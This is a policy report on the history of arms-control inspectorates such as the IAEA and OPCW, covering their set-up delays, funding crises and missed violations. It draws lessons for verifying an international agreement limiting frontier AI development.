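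Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Employing 3,360 people would cost about $440 million a year at the top of the inspectors' range and about $1.7 billion at the bottom of the engineers' range, both small sums compared with what the companies spend on AI.

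Finding qualified inspectors would be harder than funding them. Datacentre inspectors could come from other trades, but the 360 inspectors inside the companies would have to understand frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total, so those 360 inspectors would equal about 7% of that number.

### Trade secrets, hidden sites and political will

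The obvious objection to putting Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI is that they would learn how to build its models. AI Frontiers replies that secrets already leak, because researchers change jobs and publish, and spies and hackers can get much of the rest, so a country that raced ahead would soon see its rival catch up anyway. Scher and colleagues lend this some support by putting the American lead at only about six months. But inspectors who could read the whole project would learn faster and more reliably than spies who steal parts of it.

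The commentary's precedent is also a poor match. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but nobody learns to build a warhead by counting them, whereas an inspector who reads an AI company's code can remember the ideas in it. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors from taking away data or storage devices and would allow lighter access at sensitive sites. Inspectors could still remember what they read, and lighter access would reduce what they can find.

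Hidden sites are a greater danger to the treaties than to the companies. According to Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies could probably find a datacentre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 1,000 chips, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, would reach it in about 12 days. The estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 would be enough for hundreds of such sites.

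AI Frontiers argues that chip production is so concentrated that the two governments could compare makers' sales records with declared stocks, then check satellite images and electricity use. This would work better for new chips than for those already unaccounted for. MIRI's draft adds asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and a ban on research that would make training more efficient. Without the ban, the site a violator needed would shrink to about a third of its size each year if recent trends continued.

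Nobody has yet answered the objection about political will. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement has none today. AI Frontiers expects it to appear suddenly, because mass unemployment, terrorism or rogue AI would hurt both countries whichever one caused it. It cites a July 2026 request from more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies for the US government to support work on the tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

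China's interests may still be an obstacle. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to win a mutual one. Whole-Lab Inspection might suit Beijing better than a simple freeze because its inspectors would see the leading companies' work, but that would also make it harder to sell in Washington.

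*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. MIRI cites the 1922 naval treaty, the cap on underground nuclear tests and the START cuts as precedents, but the countries that signed those kept plenty of other ships and warheads. The paper also warns that problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. It suggests reconsidering an international AI monopoly, an arrangement many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear energy in the 1940s. A monopoly could make monitoring less invasive, though states might lose some sovereignty. It would still need inspectors to confirm that no member was running its own project.

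## The IAEA: from a speech in 1953 to inspections that could find hidden programmes

The United States briefly made an international monopoly on nuclear energy its official policy. After that plan failed, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much weaker agency in a 1953 speech. That agency became the IAEA, the usual model in calls for an international AI inspectorate. Its inspectors made their first visit more than eight years after the speech, and they had no good way to look for a hidden weapons programme until the 1990s, after they had missed one in Iraq.

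### The Baruch Plan and the speech that followed

In March 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not keep the world safe if each country ran its own nuclear industry. It recommended that an international authority own or operate every activity that could produce bomb material. Bernard Baruch took the idea to the United Nations in June and also demanded that the authority be able to punish violators without a great-power veto.

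The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first (Fischer, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1997). The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to destroy its bombs within three months and discuss controls afterwards, when only the Americans had any bombs. Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb. In 1947 Moscow offered a system of reports and inspections similar to the one most countries accepted two decades later, but the Americans and their allies thought it inadequate. The UN commission gave up in 1949 after some 200 sessions.

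David Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and worked for the Agency until the early 1980s, so he knows its history first-hand but may be kinder to it than an outsider would be. He is still blunt about its slow start.

In his speech of 8 December 1953, Eisenhower tried to get round the dispute over inspection. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. He saw it as an advantage that countries could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but almost none of it ever reached the Agency in Vienna.

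Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that spreading reactors would also spread the means of making bombs. Gerard Smith, an American official, later admitted that Molotov had understood the technology better than the US secretary of state had. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found". The United States announced in May 1954 that it would go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955, and 81 countries approved the Statute in October 1956.

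India resisted inspection most strongly during those talks. Its spokesman, the physicist Homi Bhabha, did not want "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Agency's Board, deciding how much plutonium a country could keep. India also argued that checks on natural uranium would favour countries with their own mines, and that if checks followed the material through every later use, a country that once accepted help would never be free of inspectors. France supported India on uranium. The United States, Britain and Canada kept most of the text, but India won a phrase limiting the checks to the project the Agency was helping.

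Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed that states also be allowed to invite inspectors into their own plants. Many delegates thought this naive, and the drafters did not bother to say who would pay for such visits. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections in most of the world.

### Five years with almost nothing to inspect

When the Statute entered into force in July 1957, the Agency had authority to inspect but no procedures or inspectors. The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for a safeguards division ("safeguards" is the Agency's word for its checks). In June 1958 it voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to do without the division for the time being. According to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the Agency, the Agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding.

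By then the Agency had lost its most important customers. Six Western European countries, including France and West Germany, had formed a nuclear community called Euratom, and in 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom's own inspectors check how its members used American nuclear material. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's American Director General, telegraphed a protest to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American member of the Board, warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

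The US government mainly wanted a strong and united Western Europe, but Euratom also had a working inspection system, which the IAEA lacked. The deal with Euratom kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. The Agency also lost Soviet support as a result, because the Soviet government most wanted inspections in West Germany. An AI agency that took years to open could likewise lose its work to arrangements governments had made in the meantime.

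Canada and Japan broke the deadlock. Canada in effect donated natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor so that the IAEA would have something to check, and in January 1959 the Board approved one-off rules for it by 16 votes to 2. To avoid repeating that argument for every shipment, a committee under Gunnar Randers, a Norwegian, worked on general rules, which the Board approved on 31 January 1961 (IAEA, *The Agency's Safeguards*). They covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors.

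A separate set of rules, adopted that June, restricted the inspectors. The host government could refuse any inspector and choose the route an inspector took. It would get at least a week's notice of each visit, including the inspector's name and time of arrival. In the IAEA Bulletin (1997), Fischer recalled that governments found the idea of unknown foreigners entering their most advanced facilities "little short of outrageous".

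The Agency carried out its first inspection in 1962 in Norway, where it checked the design of a research reactor that ran at almost no power. This was an easy start, since Norway was friendly and had nothing to hide. The United States offered four of its own reactors for practice. By mid-1964 the Agency had agreements covering 36 reactors in 11 states.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the model agreement

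In June 1963 the Soviet delegate startled the Board by saying that his government had always considered safeguards the Agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the Soviet Union reversed its position mainly because it was worried about West Germany's growing nuclear industry. Better relations after the Cuban missile crisis may also have helped, and the Soviets may have regretted assisting China's bomb programme. With both superpowers in favour, the Board extended the rules to large reactors, then to reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, and by 1968 to fuel factories.

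Until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, IAEA inspectors had mostly checked individual plants and shipments. The treaty required every member without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. It gave the first members 180 days to start negotiating an agreement with the IAEA and 18 months after that to finish.

A committee open to every IAEA member produced a model agreement of 116 paragraphs in nine months, from June 1970 to March 1971. The Agency had needed more than three years to agree on much narrower rules. The deadline probably helped, as did having both superpowers on the same side and an existing system to work from.

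This time the resistance came from rich countries. West Germany, its Euratom partners and Japan had to open large civil nuclear industries to inspectors, while the nuclear-weapon states did not. The objectors secured a rule limiting routine inspections to "strategic points" agreed in advance. Uranium exporters kept inspectors away from ore concentrate. The treaty also let a state withdraw material from inspection to fuel warships, and the state might then turn inspectors away by claiming that the reactor they wanted to see was a submarine prototype. Canada announced plans for nuclear submarines in 1987 but abandoned them in 1989, before anyone had used this exemption.

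Agreeing on a model was much quicker than getting the main countries to sign up to it. Euratom's members wanted Euratom to do the inspections and the IAEA to spot-check them. The Agency refused, and the two settled on parallel inspections. They signed in April 1973, but the agreement took effect only in February 1977. Japan, which insisted on equal treatment, followed that December. The Agency therefore did not begin full inspections in much of the industrial world until almost seven years after the treaty took effect.

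### How safeguards work

A state first gives the Agency the design of each plant and an itemised list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. The operator records every movement. At intervals the operator takes stock, and inspectors compare the results with the records and with measurements of their own:

unexplained material = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + measured closing stock)

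Suppose a store opens the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 120 kg. It should hold 380 kg. If inspectors find 377 kg, 3 kg is unexplained. Measurement error, material stuck in pipes or theft could account for the difference. The Agency assumes that a beginner would need about 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, to make a first bomb, and it calls these amounts "significant quantities".

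Inspectors cannot practically measure everything at every visit, so they seal containers they have already checked and install cameras where material might leave. If a seal is unbroken and the footage shows nothing unusual, they can rely on the earlier measurement. They visit more often where there is more material that could go into a bomb. If they find a breach, the matter goes to the Director General, the Board and then the Security Council, as it did after the visit to Fordow.

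Inspectors can verify the accounts only if they know how much material came in. Pakistan's power reactor near Karachi first ran on Canadian fuel, which the Agency had counted before it left Canada. Once Pakistan could make its own, the Agency no longer knew how much fuel was going into the reactor. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that inspectors could not rule out diversion there, or at a reactor in India. Nine months later he reported that extra measures at both plants had largely solved the problem. A register of imported AI chips would have the same gap if a country began making its own chips.

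The Agency now combines a state's declarations and its own inspection results with outside information, such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that collects open-source material twice a day for analysts to check. Krawec also rates how easily the Agency's tools would transfer to AI. A public database of AI developments scores high because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Nuclear safeguards begin with a compulsory inventory, but one for datacentre hardware scores low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

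### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect in February 1972, and inspectors visited its declared reactors regularly. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a nuclear weapons programme that had apparently begun in 1981. Iraq had pursued several ways of enriching uranium and had worked on a bomb design. By French and other estimates, the programme employed many thousands of people and would have cost an industrialised country more than $10 billion.

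The routine inspections had done what the Agency designed them to do. Iraq's declared bomb-usable material was still there, and the secret programme had used none of it, so the accounts balanced while Iraq worked towards a bomb. Some of that work went on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited. The reactors were at one end of the site, and a high earth bank hid much of the rest. Fischer doubts that more inquisitive inspectors would have learned much more, given the limits on where they could go.

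On paper, inspectors could have gone further, because the model agreement allowed "special inspections" anywhere in a country if the Agency thought the state's information was inadequate. The state had to consent, but if it refused, the Board could demand access. Before 1991 the Agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared site. It had no satellites or spies to help it work out where to look, and governments that did were reluctant to share intelligence for fear of exposing their sources.

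Experts had also been preoccupied with accounting for nuclear material while Iraq was trying to build a bomb. Fischer called this preoccupation, which ran through the 1970s and 1980s, "mufomania", a word he coined from "material unaccounted for". It was reasonable to worry about unexplained material. When ten inspectors tested their methods at an American reprocessing plant in 1967, less than 0.3% of the material went unexplained, but at a large plant separating 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be 24 kg, enough for three bombs. However, experts spent years arguing about such plants in Germany and Japan, whose governments were not trying to build a bomb.

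Even the checks on declared material had a weakness. The Agency set the number of visits by the amount of material in each plant. Each of Iraq's two reactors held less than a significant quantity, so inspectors came only twice a year, although together the reactors held more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. In 1995 Iraq disclosed that it had planned to seize the fuel from both reactors just after an inspection and make a single bomb. Fischer finds the plan implausible. He also points out that if the Agency had counted the country's total, it would have inspected at least four times a year, cutting the time Iraq had before the next inspection from six months to three.

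Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN commission on Iraq's other weapons, estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for one device within 12 to 18 months. A group of weapon designers who studied captured documents in 1992 thought a crude weapon was at least three years away.

### Swabs, satellites and the Additional Protocol

In July 1991 Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board that the Agency could find secret programmes if it had intelligence about where to look, an unquestioned right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's backing. Early in 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections. The Agency also began to rely on environmental sampling, the method it later used at Fordow. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and the particles they collect can reveal enrichment even after the material is gone.

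North Korea was the first test. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992, long after the treaty's deadline. It then declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. Plutonium slowly accumulates americium as it decays, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, over several years.

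American satellite photographs also pointed to two undeclared sites, apparently for nuclear waste. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council, less than a year after the first inspectors had arrived.

The IAEA's new methods had quickly found North Korea's breach, but other governments could not make it comply. The Security Council urged it to do so but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994 but later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

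The legal changes took longer. In 1993 the Agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, which was meant to take two years. The Board approved the result, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. They can also visit other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

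The protocol binds only states that agree to it. In the IAEA Bulletin, Fischer predicted that negotiating its acceptance could again take years, and he thought inspectors would still need intelligence from governments. He also thought the Agency had to be more willing to cause controversy. He had been struck to hear that the size of South Africa's stock of 90% enriched uranium had raised eyebrows among the Agency's staff but had apparently led to no action.

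Events in Iran support his point about intelligence. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exiled opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspections followed. Iran had not accepted the protocol at the time, so this was not a fair test of it. Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but did not ratify it.

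### The five dates

| Stage | Date | Years since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | 8 December 1953: Eisenhower's speech | – |
| Legal authority | 29 July 1957: Statute in force | 3.6 |
| First inspection | 1962: research reactor in Norway | About 5 |
| First serious failure known | 1991: Iraq | 29 |
| Repair | May 1997: Additional Protocol approved | About 6 |

The set-up lag was therefore between eight and nine years. Eisenhower's speech was only a proposal, and counting instead from December 1954, when the UN General Assembly endorsed the new agency, would shorten the lag by a year. Either way, more than half of it came after the Agency had its legal authority. Recruiting was a small part of the problem. India, the Soviet Union and their allies opposed inspection, Euratom took the most promising work, and nuclear power grew more slowly than expected, so there was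 little to inspect.

Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear programme only because Iraq had lost a war, and by then the programme had been under way for about a decade. The 29 years before this first serious failure are therefore not evidence that the system worked well for that long.

Dating the repair to May 1997 also makes it look faster than it was, because by then the Board had only approved the text of the Additional Protocol. It took effect in Japan in December 1999 and in most of the European Union in April 2004, almost thirteen years after the Board found that Iraq had broken its agreement.

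## The OPCW: four years of preparation and the troubles that followed

While the IAEA took about five years to begin inspections after gaining legal authority, the OPCW, which checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and make no more, took 33 days. Governments had spent the previous four years hiring staff, buying equipment and writing procedures for it. But they left some of the hardest questions open, and several of those caused trouble later.

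### From Geneva to The Hague

Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the ban on chemical weapons for more than a decade. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had created no inspectorate, and many governments did not want to repeat that omission. In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections, and from 1988 American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a separate treaty. Some governments also rehearsed inspections, and the conference's papers for 1992 include a Spanish report on a trial challenge inspection.

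The Conference adopted the text in September 1992, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) calls it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated. On the day it opened, the signatories created a Preparatory Commission to get the future agency ready. The Commission first met in The Hague on 8 February.

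The convention would become binding 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, but no sooner than two years after signature. GAO's *Arms Control* (1994) gave January 1995 as the earliest possible date. In December 1993 a report to the OPCW Preparatory Commission warned that an early start would strain equipment testing, the laboratory, and the recruitment and training of inspectors.

Governments then ratified the convention slowly. The 65th ratification came on 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than two years after the earliest possible date. This unplanned delay accounted for slightly over half of the preparation time.

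### What the Commission prepared

The Commission delayed hiring inspectors because nobody knew when they would have work. In the first of two planned phases, a secretariat of 123 people drafted rules and bought equipment. The second phase began with the 65th ratification and raised the authorised staff to 229. In January 1997, about five months before the first inspection, 148 trainee inspectors began their courses. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement cheaply, since most of the payroll starts only once the treaty is certain to take effect.

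The OPCW Preparatory Commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment by April 1997, according to its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), and trainees were already using three-quarters of them. It had also opened a laboratory near The Hague and adopted policies on confidentiality, safety and visas, along with guidelines for inspecting plants that destroy weapons. Its budgets over the four years totaled about 146 million Dutch guilders, or roughly $80 million.

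Some of the most careful work went into instruments that would reveal only what inspectors needed to know. Chemical companies do not want foreign officials to leave with a full analysis of their products, so the Commission's experts wanted infrared instruments to have software that reported only whether a particular chemical was present. Designers of AI verification devices are trying to solve much the same problem.

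The Commission also began building a network of outside laboratories to analyse samples. It tested them by sending samples to which examiners had added chemicals. A laboratory had to identify those chemicals and report none that were absent. Of the 23 laboratories that took the 1996 test, 12 met the standard and nine reported chemicals that were not in the samples. By the end of 1997, only seven laboratories had met every requirement. The process was slow, but a wrong result in a real case could lead to a false accusation against a country. These laboratories had to show that they could analyse samples correctly, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license an IVO largely on its written plan.

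The same final report lists more than fifty matters on which the Commission could not agree, including what counts as a chemical weapon, how to conduct a challenge inspection, who pays for verification and how to appoint staff. The Commission decided everything by consensus, so any of its 162 members could block a decision. It had bought inspection equipment but had not agreed on a list of approved equipment. The members' first Conference approved a list in May 1997, less than a month after the convention took effect, which suggests that some governments had been waiting for a real deadline.

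### The first inspections

The first inspection began on 1 June 1997 at an American plant that was already destroying chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997). The Federation of American Scientists (1997) gives 4 June. By the end of the year inspectors had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, and the staff had grown to 350.

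Inspectors stay at a destruction plant for as long as it operates. They watch weapons arrive, check their type and quantity, and confirm that the plant destroys them. The OPCW counts each change of team as a new inspection, so its totals overstate the number of places visited. Monitoring destruction took 61% of all inspector days in 1997, all of it in the United States.

Industry inspections deal with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Phosgene, for instance, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how close they are to being weapons, and it also covers many plants that make other organic chemicals. Inspectors compare what a plant does with what its government declared. According to a guide from India's National Authority CWC, a visit starts with a briefing of up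 to three hours, and inspectors can then question staff and examine records.

Companies had reason to fear for their trade secrets. The Commission tried to reassure them by having one expert group work only on industry's concerns and by inviting trade associations to apply to attend the first Conference. Companies also stood to gain from the convention, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it. An AI treaty could offer a similar benefit by limiting the sale of advanced chips to non-members.

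Despite the 15,000 items of equipment, the inspectors took no analytical instruments of their own to any site in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). They analysed samples on the host country's equipment, and sometimes the host's staff did the analysis while the inspectors watched. This is a poor way to check a government independently. The inspectors' main instrument was still undergoing changes to make it acceptable to governments, and the reference library for identifying chemicals covered less than a tenth of the relevant compounds. Host governments also restricted the use of approved equipment in 37 of the year's inspections.

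### Late declarations and the American exception

Inspectors needed declarations to know where to go. 87 countries had to submit one within 30 days of the convention taking effect, but only 31 did. By the end of 1997, 73 of the 105 members had submitted one, and many of these declarations were incomplete.

The declarations were also inconsistent. Exporting and importing countries should have reported the same amount for each transfer of a chemical on the second or third list, but for more than 90% of declared transfers the figures did not match, and some differed by a factor of ten or more. Chips have serial numbers, which should make a register of chip sales easier to reconcile, but only if both governments record the numbers.

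Planners had expected far more plants than countries declared.

| Type of plant | Expected | Declared by the end of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals on the second list | 950 | 265 |
| Chemicals on the third list | 1,500 | 394 |
| Other organic chemicals | 15,000 | 3,589 |

The OPCW could not tell whether the planners had overestimated the number of plants or governments had left some out. A new AI inspectorate would face the same uncertainty about its first list of datacentres unless it could check the list against another source.

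The United States sent a long report on 29 May 1997, within the deadline, but it did not cover the American chemical industry. The industry's declarations followed only in 2000, after Congress had passed the necessary law. In the meantime, the United States and Pakistan both asked to see other countries' declarations while admitting that their own were incomplete.

The American law meant to permit inspections also weakened them. It lets the President block a challenge inspection and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the aim was to protect national security and company secrets, and that supporters of the convention feared other countries would adopt similar rules. The ban on exporting samples also made the laboratory network much less useful, since the network was meant to let trusted laboratories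 in other countries check a result.

### The cash shortage of 2001

In January 2001 José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who had led the OPCW since 1997, told its Executive Council that the organisation would be 6 to 7 million euros short that year, roughly a tenth of its budget. Kelle (2001), in *Implementation on a Low Flame*, traces much of the problem to how members paid for verification, an issue the Commission had left open.

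Countries with chemical weapons had to repay the OPCW for inspecting their weapons sites, but only after the inspections. In 1997 the United States had pressed for the OPCW to pay most of these costs first, according to the Acronym Institute. By 2001 the United States and Russia owed more than 80% of the outstanding repayments. Both were also destroying weapons more slowly than planned, so the OPCW carried out fewer inspections and had less to bill them for. Its costs did not fall by as much. Bustani pointed out that about two-thirds of the expected repayments were for inspectors' salaries, which the OPCW had to pay whether or not the inspectors travelled (OPCW 2001).

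Members were also late with their ordinary dues. At the end of April, 60 of 143 had paid nothing for the year. Large contributors that paid late did more damage than poor countries in arrears, since the 31 members that had lost their votes for long-term non-payment owed only about 660,000 euros in total.

Underspending hid the flaw at first. The OPCW finished 1997 with 36 million of its 89 million guilders left over, but once it was fully staffed, it had no surplus to cover the gap.

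GAO's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons Needs Comprehensive Plan* (2002) found that the OPCW conducted only 200 of the 293 inspections planned for 2001. Inspectors had to stay at destruction plants while they were operating, so most of the cuts fell on industry, where inspectors made 75 of 132 planned visits. Lack of money did not explain all of the other 36 missed inspections, because some destruction plants were not running. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament, the OPCW also froze hiring, and the post of head of administration was vacant for much of the year.

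Members complained about the cuts but would not pay much more. For 2002 the secretariat first asked for a 24% budget increase. It got 2.8%, the most the United States would support, and after inflation that was a cut.

An AI inspectorate with resident teams in declared datacentres could easily repeat this. The resident teams would have first claim on the money, and the inspectorate would cut visits to less obvious sites first.

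### A dismissal and a rule about staff

The United States blamed Bustani, accusing him of mismanagement and of giving the OPCW inappropriate roles, including by trying to interfere with UN weapons inspections in Iraq. The British ambassador told him on 15 March 2002 that he should resign, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). He refused, and in April the members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions.

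Bustani said the real reason for his dismissal was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled that it was unlawful and awarded him compensation. The budget problems were real, but many came from late payments and unrealistic plans by the governments that criticised him. GAO could not settle the wider charge of mismanagement. When its staff visited The Hague in May 2002, the OPCW and the US State Department limited their access, and they could not interview anyone from the verification or inspection divisions.

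The United States paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget. The head of an AI agency funded mainly by the United States and China would know that annoying either government could get them dismissed. A fixed term that members could end only for proven misconduct would help, though it would not stop a government from withholding its dues.

The members had also agreed that most staff should leave after seven years, so that the OPCW would not fill up with career officials. Staff began on three-year contracts that the OPCW could renew annually. But members did not agree until 2003 on when the seven years had started, which made it hard to plan recruitment. With about 500 posts, the OPCW would lose around 70 people a year under the rule even if everyone stayed for the maximum time. Many of them would be inspectors with skills that no university teaches. Such a rule might do less harm in AI, where methods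 go out of date quickly, but departing inspectors would probably work for the companies they had inspected.

### The challenge inspection that nobody requested

Routine inspections cover sites that a government has declared. An undeclared site can be inspected only if another member requests a challenge inspection. No member had done so by December 2003, according to GAO's *Delays in Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention Raise Concerns About Proliferation* (2004), and no request since then is publicly known.

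In 2001 the State Department said that China, Iran, Russia and Sudan had not fully declared their chemical weapons programmes, but the United States did not request an inspection of any of them. A request could expose the intelligence behind it, and an inspection that found nothing would make the suspect look innocent. The accused country could also ask for an inspection in return. The United States was in a weak position to demand access, since its own law let the President refuse inspectors access. In 1997 Bustani had asked members whether a country that was itself breaking the rules should be able to challenge another.

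Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, and members may settle doubts privately because the option exists. Nobody can measure either effect. But a government planning to cheat in 2026 would know that no member has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, and would probably not worry much about being the first to face one.

### Missed deadlines and Libya's hidden weapons

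The convention required members to destroy their chemical weapons by April 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia had declared 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000. Russia missed its first target, to destroy 1% by April 2000, and took three more years to reach it. GAO estimated in 2004 that Russia might not finish until 2027 and that the United States would finish in 2014. Russia finished in 2017, ten years earlier than estimated, and the United States in 2023, nine years later than estimated.

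Inspectors watched the work and reported how far behind it was, but they could not build destruction plants or make Congress and the Russian government pay for them, so these delays were not failures of inspection.

Inspectors failed to detect some of Libya's chemical weapons. Libya joined the convention in 2004 and declared 23 tonnes of chemical weapons in the most dangerous class. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities declared more mustard agent and mustard-filled shells that the old government had hidden. As in Iraq twenty years earlier, inspectors learned of the hidden weapons because a government had lost a war. They have also spent years questioning the declaration Syria made when it joined in 2013.

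### The OPCW's five dates

| Stage | Date | Years since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision | 13 January 1993: convention opened for signature | – |
| Legal authority | 29 April 1997: convention in force | 4.3 |
| First inspection | 1 June 1997: American destruction plant | 0.1 |
| First serious failure known | January 2001: cash shortage | 3.6 |
| Repair | 2003: all planned industry inspections completed | 2 to 3 |

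The OPCW's set-up lag was 4.4 years, about half of the IAEA's, but much of the gap comes from where each count starts. The IAEA's starts with a speech, before anyone had drafted its Statute, while the OPCW's starts after diplomats had finished a long and detailed treaty. Measured from the approval of its Statute's text, the IAEA took between five and six years to make its first inspection, so the OPCW was only one or two years faster. The larger difference is that almost all of the OPCW's wait came before its members had any obligations, so countries were not bound for long by rules that nobody could check.

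The problems were only partly fixed in 2003. That year the OPCW made all 132 of its planned industry visits, and members raised its next budget by more than 6%, but OPCW officials expected late payments to recur. There is no date for a fix to the problem of Libya's hidden weapons, because the power to look for undeclared sites already existed, though another member would have had to use it.

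## Inspectorates that started quickly or ahead of their treaty

The OPCW took more than four years to go from a signed treaty to its first inspection, and the IAEA took longer. Other inspectorates have started within a year. They are the best evidence that an AI inspectorate might be quick to set up, but they were fast for particular reasons, and most of them missed something important at first.

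| Inspectorate | Political decision | Legal authority | First real inspection | Set-up lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US On-Site Inspection Agency | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | July 1988 | About 7 months |
| UN Special Commission in Iraq | 3 April 1991 | 3 April 1991 | 9 June 1991 | 67 days |
| PCAOB, the US audit regulator | 30 July 2002 | 30 July 2002 | June 2003 | About 10 months |
| OPCW mission in Syria | 27 September 2013 | 27 September 2013 | Early October 2013 | Under two weeks |
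| Nuclear test-ban organisation | 24 September 1996 | None yet | None yet | 30 years so far |

### American and Soviet missile inspectors

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, about 2,700 missiles in all. The United States had no agency to inspect Soviet bases. Reagan ordered one on 15 January 1988, and the Pentagon founded the On-Site Inspection Agency eleven days later. Harahan (1993), the agency's official historian, reports in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* that its director started on 1 February and about 40 staff followed a week later.

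The director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke fluent Russian and had been a military attaché in Moscow. Some of his officers had served in units that operated the missiles the treaty banned, and others had helped negotiate the treaty. The armed services could simply assign such people to the agency. Planners expected the agency to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. In June it rehearsed a Soviet visit at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*.

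The first teams flew in on 1 July, 30 days after the two leaders exchanged ratification documents. In 60 days American inspectors carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to Harahan's chapters, republished online by the Federation of American Scientists. They could work this fast because both governments had already listed their sites and missiles, so the teams mostly had to count what was there.

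American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years before the agency was created, and a 1986 agreement in Stockholm had allowed small teams of officers to observe large military exercises. Countries carried out only five such inspections in 1987, so they provided limited practice.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Counting missiles at a base does not stop a factory from making more, so the treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where Soviet workers had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and the Soviets went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the Pershing II missile.

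The American inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside the missile factory because any finished missile had to leave it. On their first day, the 19 inspectors began patrolling the 4.7 km perimeter and checking every road vehicle and railcar that left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They worked in pairs, in shifts around the clock. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each side kept an original copy of the monthly report.

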